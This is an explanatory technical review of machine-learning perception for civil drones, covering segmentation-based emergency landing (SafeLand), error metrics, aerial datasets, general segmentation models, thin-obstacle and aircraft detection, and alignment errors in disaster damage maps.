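# Machine-learning perception in drones: safety, reliability and assurance

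## How does a drone turn camera images into decisions?

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Civil drones inspect power lines, carry parcels, map building sites and help in searches for missing people. For most of their history, a person on the ground has done the looking and the steering. Software now does part of that work. In the first step, which engineers call perception, a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) turns the drone's camera images into a description of the scene. Other software then uses the description to choose where to fly or land.

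Semantic segmentation, the most detailed form of image classification, gives every pixel a class label, such as road, person or grass. A drone looking for a landing place can use these labels to avoid people and traffic, but a wrong label can send it towards them.

### From the camera to the motors

*SafeLand* (Gross, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system that lands a drone on ground it has no map of. The system is simple enough that we can follow one image all the way through it. The drone carries a camera that points straight down, a small sensor that measures height above the ground, an onboard computer and a flight controller.

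The camera produces a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network replaces each pixel's three numbers with 20 scores, one for each class. These scores don't indicate physical size, so a green patch 300 pixels wide could be a lawn or a football pitch. The software then uses the drone's position, orientation and height, along with the geometry of the lens, to project the labelled pixels onto a ground plane measured in metres. It assumes that the ground is flat, which Gross and colleagues list as a limitation.

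Any single image contains mistakes, so the system merges each new map with the earlier ones. For each map cell, it multiplies the previous class probabilities by the new evidence and rescales them (Bayes' rule), then blends the result with the old map, which has a weight of 0.1. Wherever the network classifies something as a person, the software sets the evidence for "person" to 1, and the entry stays until the network assigns another class to the same place.

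The planner then receives one class per cell. It keeps the cells whose class is on a list of safe surfaces, calculates how far each is from the edge of its patch, and outputs the coordinate of the cell with the largest distance, provided that this is at least 3 metres. A behaviour tree, which is an ordered set of if-then rules, then directs the drone to fly above the spot, descend while checking that it is still safe, and climb back to 15 metres if it is not. Below 2 metres the drone lands without further checks. The flight controller receives the target position and sets the motor speeds, using satellite positioning and motion sensors to hold the course. It cannot check whether the target is a good place to land.

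On the drone's own computer, the network alone handles 12 images a second, but the whole chain runs only 1.3 to 3.2 times a second, depending on how much electrical power the computer is allowed to draw. A drone moving at 5 metres a second therefore travels 1.6 to 3.8 metres between results. The camera can add further delay. In the flight test in *FlyPose* (2026), a paper on a system that reads human gestures from the air, images reached the onboard computer about 300 milliseconds after the event.

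### Other ways of reading an image

Segmentation suits landing because the shape of the free area matters. Other jobs need other outputs.

Object detection draws a box around each object and names it, which is enough for a drone that searches for a person or counts cars. It also takes comparatively little computing power. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) processes 24 images a second on a small onboard computer that draws about 11 watts.

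Depth estimation gives a distance for each pixel. A tree-pruning drone needs these distances to bring its saw to a branch, and *Real-Time Branch-to-Tool Distance Estimation for Autonomous UAV Pruning* (2026) shows how hard they are to estimate accurately on the drone's own computer. At a working distance of 2 metres, the two fastest networks were wrong by an average of 58 and 112 centimetres. The paper recommends a slower network with an average error of 64 centimetres, in the hope that averaging over several images will reduce the error.

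Tracking links detections over time, so that a person who appears in successive images is recognised as the same person. Safe2Ditch, an earlier emergency-landing system, tracks moving obstacles around its landing site. Gross and colleagues attribute its slower reactions to this tracking. Visual navigation estimates the drone's own position or movement from the images, for instance to hold a course when the satellite signal drops out. SafeLand uses neither tracking nor visual navigation. It places its map using the position that the flight controller supplies, so any error in that position carries over to the map.

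### Scoring a segmentation

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that it assigns to the class or that really belong to it. Suppose a network labels 40 pixels as "person", 50 pixels really show a person, and 30 pixels are in both groups. Together the groups cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. The 10 pixels wrongly labelled "person" are false positives, and the 20 person pixels the network missed are false negatives.

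A network could reach the same IoU of 0.5 by labelling 25 of the 50 true pixels and nothing else, or by labelling 100 pixels that include all 50. These are very different errors for a drone about to land. With the first error, half the person is missing from the map. With the second, the drone stays further away than it needs to.

The mean IoU over all classes, mIoU, doesn't show how much scores vary between classes. *Prototype-Based Low Altitude UAV Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Gao and Zhao, 2026) describes a network built for drone images that scores 71.9% mIoU on a set of city scenes, with an IoU of 92% for buildings and 42% for humans. SafeLand's network has a similar mean, 70.2%, with 70% for persons and under 2% for bicycles. That mean also covers only 15 of the 20 classes. Gravel is one of the unscored classes because the test images contain none, yet the field tests treated it as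 a safe surface. Gross and colleagues cite the successful landings as evidence for the unscored classes. This is some reassurance, but a landing tests the label at one spot rather than over many images, as an IoU does.

### Why the view from above is hard

The detail in an image depends on its ground sampling distance, the metres of ground that one pixel spans. For a camera that points straight down, this distance equals the camera's height times the width of a pixel on the sensor, divided by the focal length. If an image 4,000 pixels wide covers 100 metres of ground, each pixel spans 2.5 centimetres, and a person half a metre across is 20 pixels across in the image. At twice the height, the person is 10 pixels across and covers a quarter of the area. Software often shrinks the image as well. One widely used general model requires a width of 1,008 pixels, which reduces the same person at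 the original height to 5 pixels across.

Height also changes what a network has to recognise. *MESSI* (Pinkovich, Matalon and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect using images of the same streets taken from several heights. A network trained only on images from 100 metres lost accuracy steadily as the drone descended, which is a problem for a landing system. Accuracy suffered less when a network was trained at low heights and tested at greater ones. The camera's angle matters too. An image taken from straight above shows only a building's roof. When the camera is tilted, the walls are also visible, the building hides part of the street behind it, and the ground sampling distance varies from the bottom of the image to the top.

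Labelled examples are scarce because people have to label them by hand. Most images in *VDD* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) took about three hours each to label. The shortage most affects recognition of small and rare objects. On MESSI's test images, the best network reached an IoU of 90% for vehicles, 43% for persons and 27% for bicycles.

The computer is another constraint, because it has to share the drone's battery and payload. Pinkovich and colleagues cut each image into nine overlapping tiles because most networks could not process a whole image, even on a desktop graphics card. Their most accurate network needed 317 milliseconds per tile, or nearly three seconds for the full image. Their fastest needed 9 milliseconds per tile, but its mIoU was 35%, compared with 53% for the most accurate.

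### The public datasets

A few public datasets supply most of the training and test images for drone segmentation. The figures below come from Cai, Pinkovich, Zhang and their colleagues, who do not always count the same way.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Height (m) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVid | 420 | 8 | about 50 | City streets, camera tilted at 45° |
| UDD | 141 | 6 | 60–100 | Campuses and towns |
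| VDD | 400 | 7 | 50–120 | Urban, industrial, rural and natural scenes, three camera angles |
| AeroScapes | 3,269 | 12 | 5–50 | Low-resolution video frames, often repetitive |
| ICG Drone Dataset | 600 | 20 | 5–30 | Houses from close above |
| MESSI | 2,525 | 15 | 10–120 | The same Israeli streets at several heights |

For comparison, Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes taken from cars, has 5,000 finely labelled images. Newer drone datasets add other sensors. The one in *Graph-based Semantic Calibration Network for Unaligned UAV RGBT Image Semantic Segmentation* (2026) pairs colour images with thermal ones and has 61 classes.

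Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, partly because their makers separate training and test images in different ways. Cai and colleagues split VDD at random, so the test images show places that also occur in the training images, and their networks reach up to 86% mIoU. UAVid keeps all the images from a video in the same set. MESSI's test images come from neighbourhoods that are not in its training images, and the best result there is 53%. MESSI also has more classes, so the split doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, MESSI's test is closer than VDD's to what a drone faces when it has to land somewhere unplanned.

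### Specialised and general models

The networks described so far learned a fixed list of classes from drone images. A general segmentation model learns from a huge, varied collection of mostly ordinary photographs, and the user specifies what to find. The best known are Meta's Segment Anything Models (SAM). The first, from 2023, outlined whatever a user clicked on but could not label it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model that detects, segments and tracks objects specified by a short phrase or an example. A 2026 update, SAM 3.1, speeds up video processing by handling all tracked objects together. The aerial tests that follow used SAM 3.

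*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (Dabaja and Celik, 2026) tested the model on satellite and aerial images without retraining it. Results were poor when the model was given only class names, but a box around one true example raised accuracy sharply. Dabaja and Celik suggest that the model learned words from ground-level pictures, so it associates "school" with façades and windows that an overhead image does not show. The boxes came from the correct labels for the test images, which a drone in flight would not have.

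Researchers have therefore worked on the wording of the prompts. *Prompt-Calibrated SAM 3 for Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of describing the same classes to the same model. Plain class names gave an average of 51% mIoU over three datasets. Free-form descriptions from a language model lowered it to 44%, and a filtered list of descriptions raised it to 56%. In a follow-up, *ROSE-SAM3* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), removing one safeguard from the procedure for choosing phrases lowered the score on UDD from 74% to 30%, with no change to the network. Anyone who puts such a model on a drone would have to test the phrases as carefully as the network.

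Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SegEarth-OV3* that a long list of class names produces false alarms for classes absent from the image, such as a "sports field" where there is only low vegetation. They reduce these by multiplying each class's map by SAM 3's estimate of how likely the class is to appear anywhere in the image.

With these aids, the general model's results come close to those of the specialised models. The middle column shows the better of Song et al.'s two results, and the right-hand column shows the range Cai et al. obtained from seven networks trained on drone images.

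| Dataset | SAM 3 with chosen phrases, no aerial training (mIoU) | Networks trained on the dataset (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| UAVid | 60% | 72–80% |
| UDD | 74% | 76–86% |
| VDD | 68% | 75–86% |

The comparison is rough because the class lists and test images differ. Cai and colleagues merged some of UAVid's classes and dropped humans, which makes the task easier. With the original eight classes, Zhang and colleagues reach the 71.9% given above, and Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OCCA-Seg*, reach 68.9%. *Zero-Parameter Geometric Gating for Temporally Stable Low-Altitude UAV Video Semantic Segmentation* (2026) cites higher published UAVid results, 77 to 81%, for another network. Whichever of these figures is used, training on the right kind of image gives better results, by a couple of points to about twenty.

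The margin is shrinking, though. The best training-free method built on older models scores 46% on UAVid, against 60% with SAM 3. Specialised models also need to be trained on the right images. Song, Yang and their co-authors list models trained on labelled overhead images from other sources, and most score between 20 and 26% on UAVid, far below SAM 3. *DINO Soars* (2026) reports a similar result for DINOv3, a general image model. On a standard benchmark, the version trained on ordinary photographs beat both the version trained on satellite images and purpose-built satellite models.

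A method that improves results on one drone dataset may also make little difference on another. In *Restrict, Don't Retrain* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, guides a segmentation network. The guidance added about 15 points of mIoU on two drone datasets but made no significant difference on UAVid or UDD. On UAVid, the vision-language model located objects in only 19 images, which the paper attributes to the varied viewing angles.

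Speed is the more immediate obstacle. The ROSE-SAM3 method runs at about 2.5 images a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, which a small drone can neither carry nor power. *Exploring SAM Supervision for Fine-Grained UAV Target Segmentation under Data Scarcity* (2026) instead uses SAM on the ground to label training images for a small network that can run on the drone. Cai and colleagues tried the original SAM for labelling in 2023 but went back to drawing outlines by hand, because SAM often failed to isolate the region they wanted, even after many clicks.

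### Misses, false alarms and flight out of sight

At the level of a flight, a miss is a hazard the software fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of a hazard that isn't there. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. If the software reports a person on the slightest evidence, it will miss fewer people, but the drone will stop more often for shadows. SafeLand's rule about people deliberately leans toward false alarms.

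The trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms can be severe for wires and branches. In *Early-Fusion Cue Analysis for Thin-Obstacle Semantic Segmentation in UAV Navigation* (2026), a network using only colour images found 65% of the pixels that belonged to thin obstacles, and only 23% of the pixels it flagged were correct. Adding depth measurements raised these figures to 86% and 27%. Misses fell by more than half, but nearly three in four flagged pixels were still wrong. Pixel counts somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a drone can avoid a cable after detecting only part of it, and a false pixel right beside the cable does little harm.

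A remote pilot who can see the drone directly may notice when its perception system misses a cable or delays a landing because it mistakes a bush for a person. In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the pilot can no longer catch these errors this way. Perception, together with the operator's other sensors and precautions, must then cover everything the pilot used to watch for, including other aircraft, which a camera pointing straight down will never show. False alarms also become more serious, because a drone that keeps rejecting good landing places uses up its battery.

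A drone can send its images to a person or a large computer on the ground, but a slow radio link can delay the response. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) works with a link of about 100 kilobits a second, which takes about 8 seconds to send one small image. Including the remote model's reply, the round trip takes roughly 10 seconds, during which a drone at walking pace travels 10 metres. The paper's system therefore runs entirely on board. Onboard processing also takes time, and it uses more of the drone's energy. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) measured about 26 joules and, by its figures, about 2.7 seconds for one answer from a vision-language model running entirely on the drone. Moving the language half of the model to the ground cut this to 15 joules of the drone's energy and 2.1 seconds, not counting radio transmission time.

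## How does a segmentation error become a danger in flight?

A segmentation error becomes dangerous when it leads the drone to do something unsafe. A drone that mistakes a road for a lawn could land in front of a car, but mistaking a lawn for gravel makes no difference if the drone is allowed to land on either. The danger is clearest in emergency landing, in which a drone chooses and reaches a landing place after a failure, because it has to come down somewhere and may have little more than its camera to guide it.

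### Ranking the outcomes of a bad landing

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) ranks what could happen on the ground if a medical delivery drone came down in a city. The drone weighs 7 kilograms, carries equipment such as a defibrillator and flies at about 120 metres. If it fell from that height without air resistance, it would hit the ground at 48.5 metres a second (√(2 × 9.81 × 120)), with a kinetic energy of 8.23 kilojoules.

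| Outcome | Severity |
|---|---|
| The drone causes an accident involving vehicles | 5 (several deaths) |
| The drone injures people on the ground | 4 (one death) |
| A fire after the crash threatens wildlife and the environment | 3 (serious injury or damage) |
| The drone hits a building, bridge or power line | 3 (serious injury or damage) |
| The drone hits a parked vehicle | 2 (slight injury or damage to the drone) |

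Guerin and colleagues lower the severity of hitting a person from 4 to 2 if the drone has a parachute. A drone slowed to 5 metres a second, for example, has about 90 joules of energy, roughly a hundredth of the free-fall figure. The severity of the road accident stays at 5, because most of the energy comes from the traffic. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 145 kilojoules. A busy road is therefore a worse place to land under a parachute than a spot where someone is standing. The paper's first requirement for a landing system is to avoid roads at all costs, with a margin wide enough to allow for the parachute's drift.

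Some of the earlier landing methods that Guerin and colleagues review instead count flat roads as safe. More recently, *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that may choose a road if it is free of traffic. The system gives every pixel a risk value and, for each spot on the ground, keeps the highest value since the emergency began. A lane therefore stays marked as risky after a car has driven through it, but it isn't marked until one does. In the tests with moving traffic, landings took 15 to 17 seconds on average. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 200 metres in that time, so a car that will reach the landing spot could still be outside the camera's view when the drone picks it.

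Grading risks has some advantages over banning roads outright. When no good landing site is within reach, a drone has to pick the least bad one, and a quiet lane may be better than a crowded square. Guerin and colleagues are particularly concerned about busy roads, but the images they used to train their network have no label for "busy", so their method avoids all roads and cars. Avoiding them all seems safer until drones can judge how much traffic a road carries.

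### Errors with unequal costs

Mistaking a road for grass is more dangerous than mistaking a tree for grass. The first error may lead the drone to land among traffic. The second may land it in the branches, which will probably damage it but is much less likely to kill anyone. The opposite error, labelling a lawn as road or trees, removes one possible landing place, which is serious only if there are few others or the battery is nearly empty. Pixel accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it counts every wrong pixel equally.

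A planner can account for some errors being worse than others if it receives probabilities as well as labels. Suppose that landing on a road is 1,000 times as bad as passing up a good lawn, and that a patch of ground is road with probability *p* and lawn otherwise. Landing there has an expected loss of 1,000*p* and moving on has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so landing is better only when *p* is below about 0.1%. A planner that uses only the most probable label would land even if *p* were 40%, because lawn would still be more likely than road.

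The factor of 1,000 is invented, and a real one would be hard to find. Severity levels are only ranks, so we can't tell from them how many times worse a 5 is than a 2. The rule also needs trustworthy probabilities. Guerin and colleagues point out that a standard network's scores don't measure its confidence, so they add a separate check during flight.

A cruder approach is to group the classes by danger. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 labels into six risk levels, from 0 for surfaces such as grass and gravel to 5 for people. Confusing two classes on the same level no longer counts as an error, and mIoU rises from 41% to 58%. The grouping depends on the labels, though, and the training images have no road class, so a road would presumably count as "paved area", at level 1.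 An empty road would then rank as a better landing place than a roof or a tree, the reverse of what Guerin and colleagues' ranking implies.

The remaining errors tend to understate the risk. For people, the network put fewer than 80% of the pixels on the right level, and for most levels it put up to 15% of the pixels on a safer one. Loera Ponce and colleagues attribute this to the images, in which grass and paving fill most of each picture and surround everything else, so the network tends to predict them. In a picture from outside the dataset, it labelled a car as a landing marker, which is on level 0. It also labelled an air vent as a person, but that error would only have kept the drone away from the vent. The researchers suggest widening the high-risk areas on the map, which helps if the network has found part of a person but not if it has missed the person entirely.

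### How a good average hides a missed person

An image of 1,024 by 576 pixels, with each pixel spanning 6 centimetres of ground, covers about 61 by 35 metres. A person seen from above, perhaps 50 by 30 centimetres, fills about 40 of its 590,000 pixels, or 0.007%. A network that misses this person but gets everything else right labels 99.993% of the pixels correctly.

Public datasets have the same imbalance. *UAVid* (2018) introduced a dataset in which people make up less than 0.2% of all pixels. One person may fill fewer than 100 pixels, while a building may fill more than 10,000. According to the paper, researchers normally leave such small classes out of training and evaluation.

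The IoU for "person" avoids part of the problem because it ignores correctly labelled background. But it is calculated from pixels, so people who appear larger count for more. At 1 centimetre per pixel, the person in the example fills 1,500 pixels, about the same number as 36 people at 6 centimetres per pixel. If a test set contained equal numbers of people at both scales, a network that outlined all the near ones perfectly and missed all the distant ones would still have a person IoU of 97%. A drone that searches for a landing place from high up needs to find the distant ones.

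Averaging over classes also hides poor results on individual classes. The mIoU of 70.22% that Gross and colleagues report for SafeLand includes scores of 39.14% for obstacles and 1.88% for bicycles. If the network missed every person, its score for that class would drop from 70.09% to zero, but the mean would fall only to 65.5%. "Sky", at 97.40%, counts as much as "person", although the system's camera points straight down.

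Several measures give more weight to the errors that matter. The simplest approach is to favour recall, the share of true hazard pixels that the network finds, over precision, the share of pixels labelled as hazards that are correct. The F2 score does this, and *Early-Fusion Cue Analysis for Thin-Obstacle Semantic Segmentation in UAV Navigation* uses it for cables and poles because missing an obstacle is worse than detecting a false one.

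Shaik (2024), in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic*, similarly criticizes mIoU in driving for treating all classes equally, regardless of their importance to safety. The competition's "safe mIoU" adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the true and predicted classes in a tree of categories. For a landing drone, someone would have to arrange that tree by danger, with roads far from grass, because classes with similar meanings can carry very different risks.

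*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) instead assigns a cost to each failure. Its cost detection rate is 1 minus the cost of the missed failures divided by the cost of all failures. If a test had 90 minor failures that cost 1 each and 10 collisions that cost 10 each, a system that predicted only the minor failures would find 90% of the failures, but its cost detection rate would be 1 − 100/190, or 47%. The paper covers ground-level robot navigation as a whole, not segmentation, but the formula would work for landing hazards once people had agreed on the costs.

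### Where errors get through in SafeLand

SafeLand has a safeguard at nearly every step, so it is a good system for tracing a segmentation error from the image to the landing.

Gross and colleagues trained the network on seven public datasets. In the field tests, the drone could land on grass and gravel, so anything the network mislabels as either becomes a possible landing place. The published scores measure how accurately the network labels each class, but not which wrong labels it assigns. That missing information matters for railway track, where the network's IoU is 51%. Track usually lies on crushed stone, and if the network labels some of it as gravel, the planner will treat that area as safe to land on.

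The software assumes flat ground when it projects the image onto a map, so a pixel lands in the wrong place wherever the real ground is higher or lower. The shift is the height difference times the tangent of the viewing angle. A height difference of 5 metres, viewed at 30° from vertical, shifts the pixel by 2.9 metres. An error in the drone's measured tilt also causes a shift. An error of two degrees moves the centre of the image by 35 centimetres from a height of 10 metres, and by 3.5 metres from 100 metres.

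Hausmann, Meeß and Elger described the forerunner of SafeLand in *Image Segmentation Based Emergency Landing for Autonomous and Automated Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* and measured the error in this step. From a height of about 10 metres, a square target 2 metres wide appeared 2 centimetres too large on the map. They warn that the error grows with height and on uneven ground. SafeLand rechecks its landing spot as it descends and the error shrinks, so a map that is off by a few metres at a height of 100 metres need not lead to a bad landing.

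The loss of satellite positioning is a harder case. In Guerin and colleagues' scheme, the drone hovers during a brief loss of outside services, flies home if it can still navigate, and makes an emergency landing mainly when it can no longer determine its position. SafeLand's field tests, however, used satellite positioning to line up successive maps. Hausmann and colleagues expect motion sensors to be an adequate substitute because the map covers a small area and lasts only a short time, but they did not test this in the 60 flights.

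Even when a drone hovers, tiny changes between images make the labels flicker, so SafeLand filters them over time. In a simplified example with two classes, a map cell has a 90% probability of being road, and the next image wrongly gives it a 90% probability of being grass. Bayes' rule alone would make the two classes equally likely, but the filter also blends in the old map, which leaves road at 54%. After a second wrong image, road drops to 16% and the cell becomes a landing candidate. A cell that started at 99.9% would stay road through three wrong images and change on the fourth. At SafeLand's processing speeds, four images take between one and three seconds.

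The filter removes brief errors but not lasting ones. Bayes' rule in this form treats each image as independent evidence. If the network mistakes dry, pale asphalt for bare ground in one image, it will probably do so again in the next, and the filter will then assign the wrong label a higher probability in the map.

SafeLand keeps detected people on its map, which protects someone who leaves the camera's view, but not someone the network never detects, or first detects and then labels as grass for several images. The risk map of de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues is stricter, because one detection marks the spot for the rest of the landing, even if it is a false alarm.

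That system's results also depend on what counts as a safe landing. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues replayed real videos of four urban scenes and counted a landing as successful if no high-risk pixel lay within half a metre of the landing point. The system succeeded in 90 to 100% of its landings, compared with 45 to 86% for random landings. In the hardest scene with moving traffic and pedestrians, 10% of the landings counted as failures, but 20% had something high-risk within 1 metre.

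Hausmann and colleagues chose SafeLand's 3-metre safety radius to allow for calibration errors, delays between sensors and the network's mistakes. The radius also gives the drone time to react when someone approaches the landing site. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about two seconds to cross it, and SafeLand responds to an intruder in under a second on average. A runner at 5 metres a second takes only 0.6 seconds, which may be too little time for SafeLand to respond.

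The drone looks for landing sites from at least 15 metres up and stores the ones it finds, in case the first site becomes unsafe. If it finds none, it keeps flying in the same direction. Below 5 metres, the 3-metre circle fills the whole image and the software checks only for moving objects. If one appears, the drone waits 5 seconds, then climbs if the object is still there. A fence post or garden tap is too small to show up from 15 metres, and by the time the drone is close enough to see it best, the software has stopped checking for fixed obstacles.

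Gross and colleagues end all checks at 2 metres because air pushed down by the rotors makes low flight riskier, and because the network is less reliable there, as its training data include few images from so close to the ground. If the drone descends at half a metre a second, the last 2 metres take four seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk more than 5 metres.

Gross and colleagues flew the system 60 times, 20 each at industrial, urban and rural sites, starting from 25, 50 or 100 metres. Up to three people deliberately walked into the landing zone. The drone landed in 57 flights and aborted the other three because of communication faults between its computer and its flight controller. The network never missed a person in the landing zone. It twice detected people who weren't there, which delayed the landing until later images showed that the spot was clear. These are good results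 from a realistic test, although 60 flights are too few to rule out a miss that happens once in a few hundred flights.

The paper also reports 200 simulated landings with up to ten moving obstacles and no failures. The simulator supplied the correct label for every pixel, because the network was trained on real photographs and not computer graphics. The simulations therefore tested the planner and the landing logic but not the network, so the only evidence that the network finds people comes from the field flights.

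Even a perfect label map leaves out some dangers. An empty lawn beside a stadium is a good landing place during a match, but not when the crowd comes out. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing* (2026) describes a system that uses segmentation to narrow down the candidate sites, then gives a vision-language model their images, information about nearby places and a description of the situation. In one test, the model is given the time and day, told of a football match nearby and asked which of several sites are suitable. The model runs on remote computers, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use it. The paper lists the delay caused by running the model remotely and the quality of the satellite images as limitations.

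### Cables and branches

A drone can also hit something en route that its camera barely registers. An object's width in pixels is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1-centimetre cable 10 metres away is 1,000 × 0.01 / 10 = 1 pixel wide. At 20 metres it is half a pixel wide, and its colour mixes with the background. A drone flying at 10 metres a second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so it has to detect the cable from more than 10 metres away, when the cable is less than a pixel wide.

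The scores for cables are correspondingly poor. *Early-Fusion Cue Analysis for Thin-Obstacle Semantic Segmentation in UAV Navigation* compares eight versions of four network designs. With colour images alone, their average mIoU was 43%, but their average IoU for "ultra-thin" objects such as wires and cables was 8%. Adding depth raised these figures to 46% and 12%, and the highest IoU for ultra-thin objects in any of the 32 combinations was 18%. The scores are low partly because the networks received images shrunk from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 256 by 256, which makes a vertical one-pixel cable a fifth of a pixel wide.

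Like other metrics that count pixels, IoU heavily penalizes small errors in a cable's position, and a cable predicted one pixel too far to the left can score zero. However, the images and depth measurements both came from a simulator. A real depth sensor may miss a thin wire, so adding depth could help less in practice.

Comparing successive images can also provide information. *UCorr* (2025) presents a network that finds wires and estimates their distance with a single camera by matching features across frames. The network outperforms earlier methods. Distance is important because a line in the image could be a cable just ahead or a road marking far below. The paper's premise is that the ultrasonic and camera systems drones already use don't detect thin obstacles reliably.

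Other researchers use a different sensor, the event camera. Each of its pixels records changes in brightness as they happen, instead of the camera taking whole pictures, so the edge of a wire stands out when the drone moves. *Skyshield* (2025) uses an event camera to find steel wire 0.86 millimetres thick and kite string 0.33 millimetres thick, on a computer small enough for a drone. It does better than two standard line-finding methods, but the comparison covers accuracy and speed on recorded scenes, not collisions avoided.

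*Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a drone that used radar alone to detect and avoid power lines, as well as wires only 1.2 millimetres thick. At 10 metres, such a wire would be about an eighth of a pixel wide in the image from the example camera above. This is a good reason for drones flying near power lines to carry radar as well as a camera.

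### Other aircraft

Small drones often can't carry the radar and transponder equipment that larger aircraft use to avoid each other. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) tested whether drones could use cameras instead. Their 1.6-kilogram unit has six cameras and an onboard computer that checks their images for aircraft eight times a second.

The system can track an aircraft reliably only once it spans about 14 pixels. From this, Kapoor and colleagues calculated that it can track a six-rotor drone from up to 287 metres away and a larger winged one from up to 525 metres. In head-on encounters, with closing speeds of 72 and 144 kilometres an hour respectively, that leaves 14 and 13 seconds to react. This is much more time than there is to avoid a cable, mainly because aircraft are much bigger.

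The background behind the other aircraft largely determined whether the avoidance system kept the two far enough apart. Kapoor and colleagues set up encounters in which the two aircraft would always come too close if neither turned away. The table shows how often they still came too close with the avoidance system switched on.

| Position of the other aircraft | Simulated encounters | Real encounters |
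|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon, against the sky | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
| Below the horizon, against the ground | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 |

When an aircraft is seen against the ground, the background changes too quickly for the software to track it. Kapoor and colleagues also suspect that the network learned shortcuts from its training images. The system did well in five further head-on encounters, including two at the highest closing speed. But their summary that it "consistently ensures self-separation" doesn't fit the results for aircraft flying lower than the drone. In busy low-level airspace, those aircraft would often be other drones.

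The avoidance software uses the distance and closing speed between the drone and another aircraft to calculate how near they are to breaching the minimum separation. It then makes the smallest change to the drone's speed and heading that prevents a breach. If it can do this at every moment, the drone is mathematically guaranteed to keep the minimum separation. But the calculation starts only once the network has found an aircraft, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires perception that is always accurate and never misses an aircraft. When the network does miss one, the software has no distance to use in its calculation, and the drone continues on its planned course.

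## What goes wrong when maps made from drone images contain errors?

A drone that mistakes a road for grass while landing may correct the error with its next image. But many drones only take photographs, which software on the ground turns into a map after the flight. People, and sometimes other drones, may then rely on that map for days or years. Much of the measured evidence on what goes wrong comes from disaster response, where a group at Texas A&M University has studied almost every step in mapping damaged buildings.

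### From photographs to a labelled map

A mapping drone takes heavily overlapping photographs. Software finds points that appear in several of them, such as the corner of a roof, and uses these to work out the camera's position for each shot and the shape of the ground. It then corrects each photograph for tilt and terrain and joins them into an orthomosaic, a single image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.

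*CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) presents 52 such maps from ten US disasters, with damage labels for 21,716 buildings. More than 48,000 photographs went into the maps, about ten pixels of photograph for every pixel of map. The software shifts, rotates and stretches the photographs to make them fit, which can put features in the wrong place. Surveyors can correct this using ground markers whose positions they know precisely, but responders don't always have markers after a disaster. Responders are also in a hurry, and 50 of the 52 maps came from a program that gives up some accuracy to produce a map quickly on a computer in the field.

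The group's system locates buildings on the map using outlines from a public Microsoft dataset. Another program drew these outlines from satellite images. A segmentation network assigns a damage level to each pixel, and the system adds up the results inside each outline to choose one label for the building. The labels are "no damage", "minor damage", "major damage", "destroyed" and "un-classified", which is used when an outline contains no obvious building or debris.

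The outlines can be out of date. In the dataset, 625 of them, about 3%, are labelled "un-classified", in some cases presumably because the building had been demolished before the disaster. A building newer than the satellite image has no outline, so the system gives it no label, however badly damaged it is. A missing label is harder to notice than a wrong one, and it would matter even more in a landmine survey, where people may assume that unmarked ground is clear of mines.

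A map can also be wrong because its photographs are out of date. In 2020, Hurricane Laura damaged roofs around Lake Charles, Louisiana. Hurricane Delta then tore off the tarpaulins covering them and let water in. A map made between the two storms would have understated the damage after the second.

The network also adds errors. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, trained eight networks on six of the disasters and tested them on the other four. They scored each network by macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the five classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so a network that finds 60% of destroyed buildings, and is right half the time when it reports one, scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55 for that class. The best network reached a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175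 for random guessing. The test is realistic because the next hurricane will also be new to the network, but even the best network leaves many wrong labels for people to find.

### Building outlines in the wrong place

Even a perfect network will mislabel a house if its outline on the map lies over the garden. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters*, measured how far 21,619 building outlines were from the buildings in drone maps. For about a third of the buildings, annotators drew a line from a corner of the outline to the matching corner in the image. Software applied the nearest of these corrections to the rest.

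The average offset was 2.77 metres, or 82 pixels. If an outline 10 metres wide shifts sideways by that much, 28% of it covers something other than the house. The average varied from 1.67 metres for Hurricane Ida to 4.93 metres for Hurricane Laura. The average IoU between the original and corrected outlines was 0.65, and on the worst map it was 0.24.

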